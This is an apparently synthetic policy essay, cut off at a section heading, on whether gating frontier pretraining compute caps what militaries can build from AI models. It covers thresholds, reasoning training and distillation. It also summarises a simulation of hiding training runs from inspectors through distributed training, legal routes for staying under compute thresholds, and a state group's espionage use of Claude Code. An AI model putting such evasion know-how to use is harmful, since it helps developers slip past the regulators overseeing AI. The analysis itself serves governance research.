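# Does controlling frontier pretraining still limit what militaries can build from AI models?

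## What gating pretraining means, and what a military derivative is

Compute governance is the part of AI policy that works through the chips, data centres and training runs behind AI models. Most of its proposals focus on pretraining, the first and usually the largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text or other data at scale. Pretraining looks like a natural place for a control because only a few organisations can pay for a frontier run, and a cloud company can check how much computing a customer has bought. Some proposals add that if an adapted model cannot do much more than the original, controlling the largest runs also limits what armed forces can build by adaptation. Some people accept that the original model sets this limit, others hold that later improvements that need little computing have raised it, and a third group thinks control delays militaries without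 limiting what they can build.

### From pretraining to use

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts the parameters step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The result is a base model, the starting point for adaptation. Developers measure the computation used in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common training chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore take about a thousand of these chips a year. At a rental price they call rather optimistic, the chips would cost about $7 million for that run and about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶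 FLOP, excluding staff and experiments.

Developers pay for larger runs because of scaling laws, the observed patterns in which more pretraining compute lowers a model's prediction error. Models with lower error tend to perform better on useful tasks, though Heim and Koessler stress that the link is imperfect. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes the other methods of AI development as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

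Those other methods begin with post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually with about 1% of the pretraining compute. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, a checking program or a separate reward model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. RL used little compute compared with pretraining until late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its share has grown fast since then. In a 2025 post written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that compute for this kind of training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining.

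Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's text or from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The process takes compute to train the teacher, run it to produce the training material, and train the student. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. At the higher end, Microsoft's phi-4 drew on text from OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o, and producing synthetic text of this sort took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining budget. Neither figure includes the teacher's pretraining, which somebody else may have paid for.

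Scaffolding is software around a model that supplies tools, memory, planning steps or other models to work with, and it adds no training. For example, Claude Code lets Anthropic's Claude models use a programmer's files and tools. Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs. A user can get better answers by using more of it, either by letting the model reason for longer or by sampling many answers and choosing among them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that this sometimes takes an amount of compute comparable to a small training run.

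### What a gate would be, and how much of one exists

A pretraining gate is a rule or control that prevents pretraining runs above a set amount of compute, or allows them only under certain conditions. A requirement that developers obtain a licence before starting a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP would be a gate in the full sense. Gating is narrower than "pacing the frontier", which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses for any moderation of when developers reach a given level of capability, however they reach it.

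Several governments have set regulatory thresholds in FLOP, but none requires a licence to train above them. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. It may also contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A provider that meets the obligations may train a model of any size, and the Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

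The American threshold was ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers training models above it to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the model's parameters and share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as Reuters reported in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). Nothing comparable has replaced it at the federal level. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says that bipartisan bills on frontier models face uncertain prospects under divided government, and any binding rule would also have to survive a presidential veto.

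What a compute threshold counts matters as much as how high it is set. The recitals of the EU AI Act include compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and regulators could not keep remeasuring every adapted version. They wrote in 2024, before reinforcement learning took a large share of compute, and they proposed the threshold only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. A filter can tolerate much more error in compute as a proxy for capability than a cap on what others can build.

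Laboratories have moved towards voluntary limits in the meantime. Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers agree not to cross certain values of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until their methods for monitoring AI reach a stated milestone. This would limit the quality of the base model instead of the FLOP used to train it. He set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that OpenAI and Anthropic divide text into tokens differently, which distorts a direct comparison of their scores. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining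 Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic chose this delay itself and can end it when it likes.

In practice, export controls on chips are the closest thing to a gate, because a developer without enough chips cannot carry out a large run, whatever the law allows. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe how much the American controls on sales to China have changed. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which the Pentagon now lists as a Chinese military company. Even if those chips ran no faster than the A100, Tencent's 150,000 could in principle perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia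 says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad.

Unlike a pretraining gate, export controls bind foreign buyers and leave American laboratories free to train at any scale. They also restrict every use of chips, so a military that lacks chips has trouble with RL, distillation and inference as well as pretraining. If export controls hold a military back, that alone would not prove that a limit on pretraining could do the same.

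### What counts as a military derivative

A military derivative is a system a military makes by adapting an existing model through training, tools or data. For example, an army might download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. Its engineers could fine-tune the model on doctrine, field manuals and old staff orders, then install it on a network with no link to the internet, where officers would use it to draft and check plans. The army would have done no pretraining and spent perhaps a hundredth of what the developer spent.

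Once the model runs on that network, the developer cannot see what officers ask it, restore safeguards that the engineers have trained away, or withdraw it. Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for governing models at the point of use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement (a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five), but the conclusion is hard to dispute for a closed military network. Outsiders who want to limit such a system therefore have to act before its parameters leave the developer's control, which explains much of the appeal of gating pretraining.

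A small image recogniser that a military trains from scratch on its own drone footage is not a military derivative, because it has no base model. A gate on pretraining would not cover it either, because its training run would be far too small.

### The absolute and the relative bound

The claim that a base model limits its derivatives has two versions, and much of the dispute depends on which one a writer means. The absolute bound is the claim that a derivative cannot do anything its base model could not. The relative bound is the claim that a derivative stays behind equally enhanced models that had far more pretraining.

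Testing the absolute bound requires a definition of "could not do". Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in a hundred. It will nearly always fail a single test, but it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training turns a one-in-a-hundred success into a dependable one, the absolute bound still holds, but the trained model is a very different tool for a staff officer who has no quick way to pick out the right answer.

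An invented example shows how a derivative can break the absolute bound and still obey the relative one. It uses a hundred logistics problems and two base models. The small model has open weights and took 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, while the large one is tightly controlled and took 10²⁷. The small model solves 20 problems with one attempt at each, and 30 with a thousand attempts at each. An army then fine-tunes the small model, trains it with RL, and adds a route-planning tool. The resulting derivative solves 55 problems at the first attempt. At least 25 of those are problems the base model couldn't solve in a thousand attempts, so the absolute bound has failed for practical purposes.

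Now the developer of the large model applies the same training and tool, and the model's score rises from 40 to 85. The army's system trails by 30 problems, as the relative bound predicts. It still beats the original large model, 55 to 40, but this does not contradict the relative bound, which concerns systems with equal enhancements.

The two bounds support different policies. If the absolute bound held, a gate would cap the capability of every derivative. The relative bound only ranks the smaller model below the larger one when both get the same improvements. As training methods and tools improve, the army's score on the same small base model may rise from 55 to 70 and then to 80, and the relative bound would still hold as long as the larger model, with the same improvements, stayed ahead.

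### What the cap needs

A gate on pretraining would cap military derivatives only if four premises held together:

1. Someone can control large pretraining runs, including those of governments.
2. Militaries must start from a base model that the control covers.
3. Gains made after pretraining are small, or go equally to everyone.
4. The capabilities that matter lie above what uncontrolled base models supply.

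The technical prospects for controlling large training runs are fair. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP before it begins, and a cloud company can confirm the amount without seeing the model. Political consent is harder to get. No rule now in force requires a government's permission for a run based on its size, and a state that owns its data centres has no cloud company to report on it.

A military can avoid a controlled base model by taking an open-weight model, commissioning a domestic laboratory to pretrain one, or stealing a model's parameters. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says he thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already taking parameters from American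 companies, though he offers no documented case. A single successful theft would undo the control over the stolen model.

The premise about later gains covers two cases. If the gains are small, the base model largely determines what a derivative can do. If they are large but equally available, militaries with weaker base models keep their place in the ranking while everyone's capabilities rise, so there is no longer a cap in the ordinary sense. The gains might also be large and unequal. An army has combat records, sensor data and classified plans that no company can train on, and on tasks where such data matter a lot, it might overtake a rival with a better base model.

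Whether gating pretraining puts the needed capabilities out of reach depends on the military task. An assistant that formats routine orders may need only models that anyone can already download, which no later rule can recall. A system that finds unknown flaws in an enemy's networks may need much more. Experiments on RL, distillation and scaffolding can show how large the gains after pretraining are and who gets them, but only comparing military tasks one by one can show where a better base model would make a difference.

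## The case that the base model sets the ceiling

For years, developers used almost all their computing power for pretraining, and models with more pretraining did better at nearly everything afterwards. If later training mostly brings out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, whoever controls the largest pretraining runs has considerable influence over what anyone can build from the resulting models.

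### From compute to capability

Heim and Koessler made the most careful version of this argument in 2024. It rests on the scaling laws and on the looser link between lower prediction error and better performance. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the error falls smoothly, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Still, a developer who cuts pretraining compute and keeps the same methods will generally get a weaker model.

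Fine-tuning hardly changed this in 2024 because it took so little compute. Heim and Koessler knew of no large model whose fine-tuning took more than about 14% of its pretraining compute, and the usual share was 1%. They mention one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pretraining.

They cite estimates that cheap enhancements after pretraining can improve a model as much as five to twenty times the training compute would. At the top of that range, an enhanced model with 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining would match an unenhanced one with 2 × 10²⁶. But the developer of the larger model can use the same enhancements, and they argue that some of these work better on larger models. They therefore think it unlikely that a model could "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more pretraining. They expect this relative bound to hold for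 the foreseeable future, but did not run an experiment of their own to test it.

Their advice to regulators fits the relative bound too. They wanted regulators to set thresholds by what a finished product such as ChatGPT can do, because the raw model underneath it is weaker, and to consider a safety margin of about ten times to allow for better methods in the future. They therefore accepted that a base model can become more capable after a regulator has assessed it.

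The cost figures are now out of date. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4. A regulator who counted only pretraining would miss about half the compute. The case still gives the base-model view some support, because Ord adds that the extra training, about 10²⁶ FLOP, does not seem to have improved Grok 4 very much. He calls the evidence inconclusive and suggests that reinforcement learning may be extremely inefficient for frontier models.

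Heim's own position has moved as well. In 2024 he and Koessler wrote that pretraining might become less important, but they expected any such change to be gradual. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 a month after the August version of their paper. By October 2025 Heim had co-authored a study for the European Commission's research service (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). It reports that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, for reasons that include computation at the time of use, training data generated by other models, and models that learn by playing against themselves.

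Heim and Koessler had counted only pretraining computation. Erben and colleagues instead recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They would use the total to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for scrutiny, and they say they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier. Not all four authors endorse every claim, so the study is only a rough guide to what Heim now thinks.

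A defender of the base-model view might reply that companies put less emphasis on pretraining for temporary reasons. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that they lacked the compute to scale up pretraining while also running experiments and serving customers. OpenAI was under pressure to release a better model by the summer of 2025, and the quicker way was GPT-5, a reasoning model with less pretraining than its predecessor. According to the article, those constraints are now changing, so larger pretraining runs could pay off again. GPT-5 still shows that finished models can't be ranked simply by pretraining compute. It doesn't refute the relative bound, because its predecessor had not received the same later training.

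### What pretraining supplies

The scaling laws show that pretraining matters but don't explain why later training should depend on it. The usual explanation is that to predict enormous amounts of text, a model has to learn facts, languages and ways of solving problems. Suppose an army fine-tunes a model on a thousand old movement orders. The model can learn the right format and abbreviations from them, but they contain very little about how rivers flood or how much fuel a lorry burns on a bad road. If the model handles those matters well, it probably learned about them in pretraining.

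In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, the researcher Nathan Lambert describes post-training as extracting and amplifying behaviour that the base model already has. He compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine and then improves the aerodynamics. A good team can gain more during the season than from a new chassis, although the basic car stays the same. His example is OLMoE, an open model that his team released in two versions. The average score on the team's post-training tests rose from 35 for the first version to 48 for the second, and the team left most of the pretraining unchanged.

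The OLMoE figures show that a fixed base model can have a lot of room for improvement. They don't show whether later training drew out abilities the model already had or taught it new ones, because either would raise the score. Lambert also counts the last part of pretraining, when developers switch to higher-quality text, as post-training, so some of the gain may have come from that stage.

Lambert's better argument is that reinforcement learning needs little material. An earlier project, OpenMathInstruct 2, fine-tuned models on up to 14.3 million worked mathematics examples. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can far surpass those results on a standard mathematics test. That seems too few to teach mathematics from nothing, so he infers that the training mostly strengthens behaviour the model already had. However, the model makes many attempts at each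 problem and learns from every score, so it receives more information than the number of problems suggests. A more direct test is to check whether the base model could already solve the same problems at least once in many attempts, as the pass@k experiments do.

Lambert rejects an older, stronger version of this idea. The 2023 paper *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* claimed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while later training teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to finish a model. In Interconnects, Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but he points out that the improvement shows up mainly on tests of conversation and does not always carry over to harder work. Reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can raise a base model's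 scores on a wide range of reasoning tests, which is much more than a change of style. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but thinks that drawing out existing ones is far more efficient for now. He also thinks it is often safer to assume a model was exposed to a skill in pretraining, because it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new.

An army has a particular reason to care about the size of its base model, since it may have very little data in the field that interests it. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how far pretraining can make up for such a shortage. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some saw only Python. Others first trained on ordinary text, or on a mix of text and code in other programming languages, and then moved on to Python. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked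 out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do as well without pretraining. They called this amount the effective data transferred, and it followed a simple formula:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters in the model, and k, α and β are fitted constants. For models pretrained on text and fine-tuned on Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Making the model ten times larger therefore multiplied the transferred data by about 2.4 (10^0.38), roughly the same effect as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data, which multiplied it by about 2.3 (100^0.18).

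An army with ten thousand staff orders in its archive can't easily produce a million. If the same relation held for staff orders, a larger base model would be the only practical way to get a gain of that size, and a limit on large pretraining runs would constrain armies most in fields where military data are scarce. This is probably the strongest argument that controlling pretraining would restrain military derivatives in particular.

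The evidence is narrow, though. Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target, Python, and measured prediction error, not whether the models could write working programs. They say it is unclear whether the results would extend to reinforcement learning. The formula also holds only while fine-tuning data are scarce. When data were plentiful, pretraining made the smallest models worse than models trained on Python from the start, although the researchers did not know whether the same would be true of large models.

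Their results also suggest that the content of pretraining matters as well as its scale. With 300,000 characters of Python for fine-tuning, the fitted constants imply that pretraining on a mix of text and code transferred nearly four times as much data as pretraining on text alone. A model pretrained only on text would need to be more than thirty times larger to get the same gain. A FLOP limit does not restrict what developers train on, so a military that can pretrain a modest model on well-chosen material might recover part of what it loses in size.

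### Whether large runs can stay hidden

Even if pretraining matters, regulators can control it only if they can find the runs. Pretraining has looked easy to find because it has needed more compute and more communication between chips than any other phase of training. In an ordinary run, thousands of chips each work out a correction to the model's parameters and combine their corrections before taking the next step. This requires very fast connections, so developers put the chips in one place. A frontier data centre uses so much electricity and land that outsiders can track it with satellite images and power grid monitoring. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier to spread across several sites.

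Newer training methods weaken this advantage. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites merge their copies, which greatly reduces the data they have to exchange. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a well-funded developer who uses these methods to avoid regulation. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose technical governance team has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In his scenarios, the developer divides the hardware among many sites, each too small to need registration under the strictest existing proposal, and connects them over ordinary internet lines. Inspectors are actively searching, and the developer has at most about two years.

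The simulator starts with the total number of operations the chips perform and applies two discounts. The first covers the losses when the copies of the model drift apart between mergers and when the sites compress the data they send each other. Rahman estimates these losses from published experiments. The second applies because a small site has little memory, so the developer has to train a model that is too small on too much text. A better-proportioned model would have reached the same quality with less compute. For each of three thresholds, the table gives his cheapest way of reaching it after the first discount and the compute that remains after both.

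| Threshold | Rule or proposal that uses it | Cost of hardware | Worth after both discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's proposed treaty | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53, a transparency law | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold and match the capability of current frontier models. His figures support the claim about thresholds better than the claim about the frontier. The largest run in the table is equivalent to about a third of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that he gives for GPT-5, a model from 2025. He considers the second discount too harsh when a model has only somewhat too much training text, but in this run the excess is about fiftyfold. The estimates also extrapolate far beyond the evidence. He fitted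 the main losses to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. The largest published run of this kind used less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

The simulation therefore suggests that a determined developer could hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at a price many governments could afford, while a hidden run at the frontier would cost billions and lose much of its value. Rahman thinks a chip registry, together with whistleblower rewards, inspections and ordinary intelligence work, would make such runs detectable again. Splitting up a run makes it less efficient, so the developer needs more chips and has more trouble keeping them off a registry.

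Detection helps only if someone has the authority to act on it, and a government that has signed no agreement can build its data centre openly.

### Who claims that a gate would be a cap

Most people who make these arguments do not claim that a limit on pretraining would cap what others can build. Heim and Koessler wanted a first filter for deciding which models to examine. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, including Heim, likewise treat a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, not an end in itself, in their 2025 law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They acknowledge that post-training and computation during use can both improve a model's performance without adding to its pretraining total. Heim went further in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, which he wrote alone. He expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, but thought the United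 States would keep its advantage in the total number of chips it could use. A country with that advantage can run far more AI, even if its rivals' best models are just as good.

Large developers and research groups often seem to describe something closer to a cap. Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient in AI development and says that Chinese laboratories have come close to American ones only because of their talent, their skill at finding loopholes in export controls, and large-scale distillation of American models. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and has an interest in the controls, but even its own account includes three ways past the barrier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says the main lesson of the past decade is that scaling compute builds better models, and calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the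 Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. These claims, like the export controls, concern compute of every kind, so they do not show what a limit on pretraining alone would achieve.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) comes closest to claiming outright that training compute caps what a model can do, under the heading "Total capabilities are still bounded by training compute". Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow in MIRI's technical governance programme, and it does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views. He grouped published benchmark results by each model's training compute and the number of tokens it produced while answering. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher, and scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens.

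Comparisons between older and newer models are hard to interpret because newer models tend to have better training methods as well as more compute. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b is cleaner because OpenAI released both models on the same day. The larger model had used nine times more training compute, and it scored higher at every number of tokens he examined.

His results also show how loose the bound is. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,000. He puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, although the two token counts differ by only about 14 times. Either way, the models with a tenth of the training compute reached the same score. An intelligence staff with a weekend to answer one hard question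 could wait for the slower model, but an air-defence crew could not.

Ruiloba Portilla also studied whether developers could use such compute-heavy answers to train better models of the same size, which he thinks may be the greater worry. He finds that developers increasingly build smaller models that are cheap to run, and that the cost of running models is falling fast, so this training material is getting cheaper to produce. He cannot tell from his data whether any developer is improving models this way, and he calls the evidence circumstantial but harder to dismiss. The treaty that MIRI's technical governance team has proposed would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and, separately, post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. The second prohibition would add very little if a limit on pretraining were enough to cap what anyone could make from a base model.

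## The case that later gains have lifted the ceiling

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, when a millionfold increase in pretraining compute produced much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten, but OpenAI quietly retired it. Since late 2024, developers have concentrated on putting pretrained models through large amounts of reinforcement learning. On the opposing view, a military with a moderately good base model might be able to do the same despite a limit on pretraining.

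In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the most that pretraining alone can achieve with the available data and chips. He thought developers might be close to it. One estimate put the world's stock of text at around 300 trillion tokens, and leading models seemed to use only about 15 trillion, yet companies were reportedly already short of good material. Caputo argues that regulators rely on having only a few leading companies to watch, and that methods other than pretraining would let many more companies reach the frontier of AI.

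Writing in January 2025, he acknowledged that people disagreed about whether pretraining had stalled. The case for a lifted ceiling requires gains after pretraining to be large, and cheap enough for people who could not have paid for the pretraining, whether or not pretraining has stalled.

### What reasoning training costs

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to the 2025 post that Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff. Their main example of the change since then is OpenAI's o1. They think OpenAI built it by giving its earlier model GPT-4o reasoning training, a mixture of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem at length. They estimate that this training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, yet o1 scored 77% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, compared with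 48% for GPT-4o. They say that spending the same compute on more pretraining would barely have changed performance.

The comparison has two weaknesses, and the authors admit only the first. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain that o1 started from GPT-4o, or how much compute its training took. The version of o1 they chose also reasons for a long time before it answers, so some of the improvement came from inference compute. They say that reasoning training works only on a strong base model, but claim that once someone has such a model, each extra FLOP of reasoning training is worth far more than another FLOP of pretraining.

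Their accounting also includes compute that falls outside the pretraining total and that most rules ignore. Developers may generate millions of answers to train the reward model that RL uses. OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

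OpenAI's GPT-5, which had less pretraining than its predecessor GPT-4.5, is a larger example. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less compute overall, even counting its post-training. Tripling post-training with the new reasoning methods became at least as useful as tripling pretraining, and it cost far less because post-training had started at about 1% of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's rough estimate, based on limited data, is that the methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would match one that had $200 million of pretraining.

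The SemiAnalysis newsletter's *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. If that is right, a rule freezing pretraining at the level of GPT-4o would not have prevented any of those models. The account comes from outside analysts, not from OpenAI.

The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, because learning how to scale post-training took many experiments. A military that copies a published method avoids much of that expense, but it still needs engineers who can make the method work on its own problems.

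OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the same post-training as the smaller model, partly because experiments on a larger model take more time and compute. For a while, the smaller model had better enhancements. An army with a small base model might gain a similar lead over a larger model, but only until the larger model's developer caught up.

### Gains outside the model

Training is only one source of later gains. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that governments and companies rely too much on testing and controlling models before release. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They use "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither pretraining nor standard post-training. Fine-tuning for a narrow purpose would count as a non-model gain, but the reasoning training that produced o1 would not, so their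 paper adds to the argument about RL rather than repeating it.

Later gains can be divided into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain. Inference gain comes from extra inference compute, and systems gain comes from scaffolding and narrow fine-tuning. Most products built on AI models add little of either, but some add a lot. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code for a spying campaign.

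Scaffolding costs little compared with pretraining, and once somebody publishes a design, anyone can copy it. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot test in advance for everything its customers might build. A military that keeps its design secret makes the problem worse, since the developer may never learn that the design exists.

They also consider the objection that the base model still limits what scaffolding and inference can do. They accept that many of the best-known systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, and they think complex scaffolds may bring larger gains on better models. Both points favour the relative bound. They reply that more people can reach dangerous capabilities as the general level rises, "even if the absolute ceiling remains at the frontier". That is a good reason to regulate more than models, but it does not mean that a weak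 base model can catch up with a strong one when both have the same tools.

### What governments can add

The part of Goemans and colleagues' scheme most relevant to armed forces is asset gain, the increase in capability from combining a model with something its developer and testers lack. Their examples include government expertise in stealth or nuclear physics, specialised hardware such as sensors, and classified data such as a list of undisclosed software flaws. A government could let a model read secret documents while it answers questions, train the model on them, or have it practise attacks on a private copy of an enemy's network.

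Other gains tend to spread, because anyone with money can buy inference compute and good scaffolds become public. But a state that knows of an undisclosed flaw in a rival's air-defence software has strong reason to keep it secret. Such secrets could let an army with a weaker base model outperform a rival with a stronger one on that task. The relative bound would still hold, but it would be a poor guide to which army had the more useful system. Asset gain does not always help the weaker side, since the United States has both the leading models and a very large store of secrets.

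Nobody outside government can say how large these gains are. A tester would have to run the same model with and without the secret material, on a test that probably needs secret knowledge to mark. Developers can work with security agencies, but Goemans and colleagues point out that results from one agency's data are hard to apply to another's. They think even the present effect is difficult to estimate, let alone forecast. To show that the gain could be large, they cite a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. If a classified archive were that useful, a base model with 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining could perform like one with 10²⁷ on the task. That result is a best case, though, and a military archive may be messy, repetitive or largely irrelevant to the task.

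Training on such material also seems to be at an early stage in the United States. In March 2026 The Decoder, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, wrote that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, the companies' models could read classified data but could not be trained on it. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data and wanted to try unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that these would be separate versions for military use only. Under the plan, frontier developers would do the training, so any asset gain would add to the capabilities of the best base models available.

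Fortune (2026) reports that most military work is unclassified, routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. For this work, OpenAI supplies the Pentagon with a version of ChatGPT that keeps users' data inside the department's environment and is not trained on it.

### Four routes under a threshold

Even where a rule does limit training, a developer may be able to stay under the limit and still get a better model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order and found four routes:

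- **Fine-tuning:** a developer trains a model to just below the threshold, then improves it in a further run that the rule may not count.
- **Model reuse:** a developer uses an existing model to teach a new one, by distillation or related methods, and saves up to about ten times the compute.
- **Model expansion:** a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and trains the enlarged version, which saves 20 to 76% of the compute.
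- **Inference:** a developer spends more compute on each answer instead of training a more capable model.

The EU's recitals close part of the fine-tuning route by counting fine-tuning toward the total. Pistillo and Villalobos thought counting all of it went too far, because people had already uploaded more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models to one website. They wanted a rule that would catch retraining passed off as fine-tuning but exempt ordinary adaptation, so they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that detectably improves a model's general performance.

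They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used estimate in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The error varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to training, so they required a fall of 2% before they would count an improvement as real. The compute needed for that fall is:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%. Under their proposal, fine-tuning would count towards the threshold once it used more than 15% of the original model's training compute.

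The calculation is reasonable for general improvement, but an army usually wants a model to get better at a few specific tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that fine-tuning can have a significant effect on narrow tasks. One of their examples, a mathematics model called Minerva, improved after a fine-tuning run that used less than 10% of the original compute, which is too small to count under their rule.

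### Will reinforcement learning grow large enough to control?

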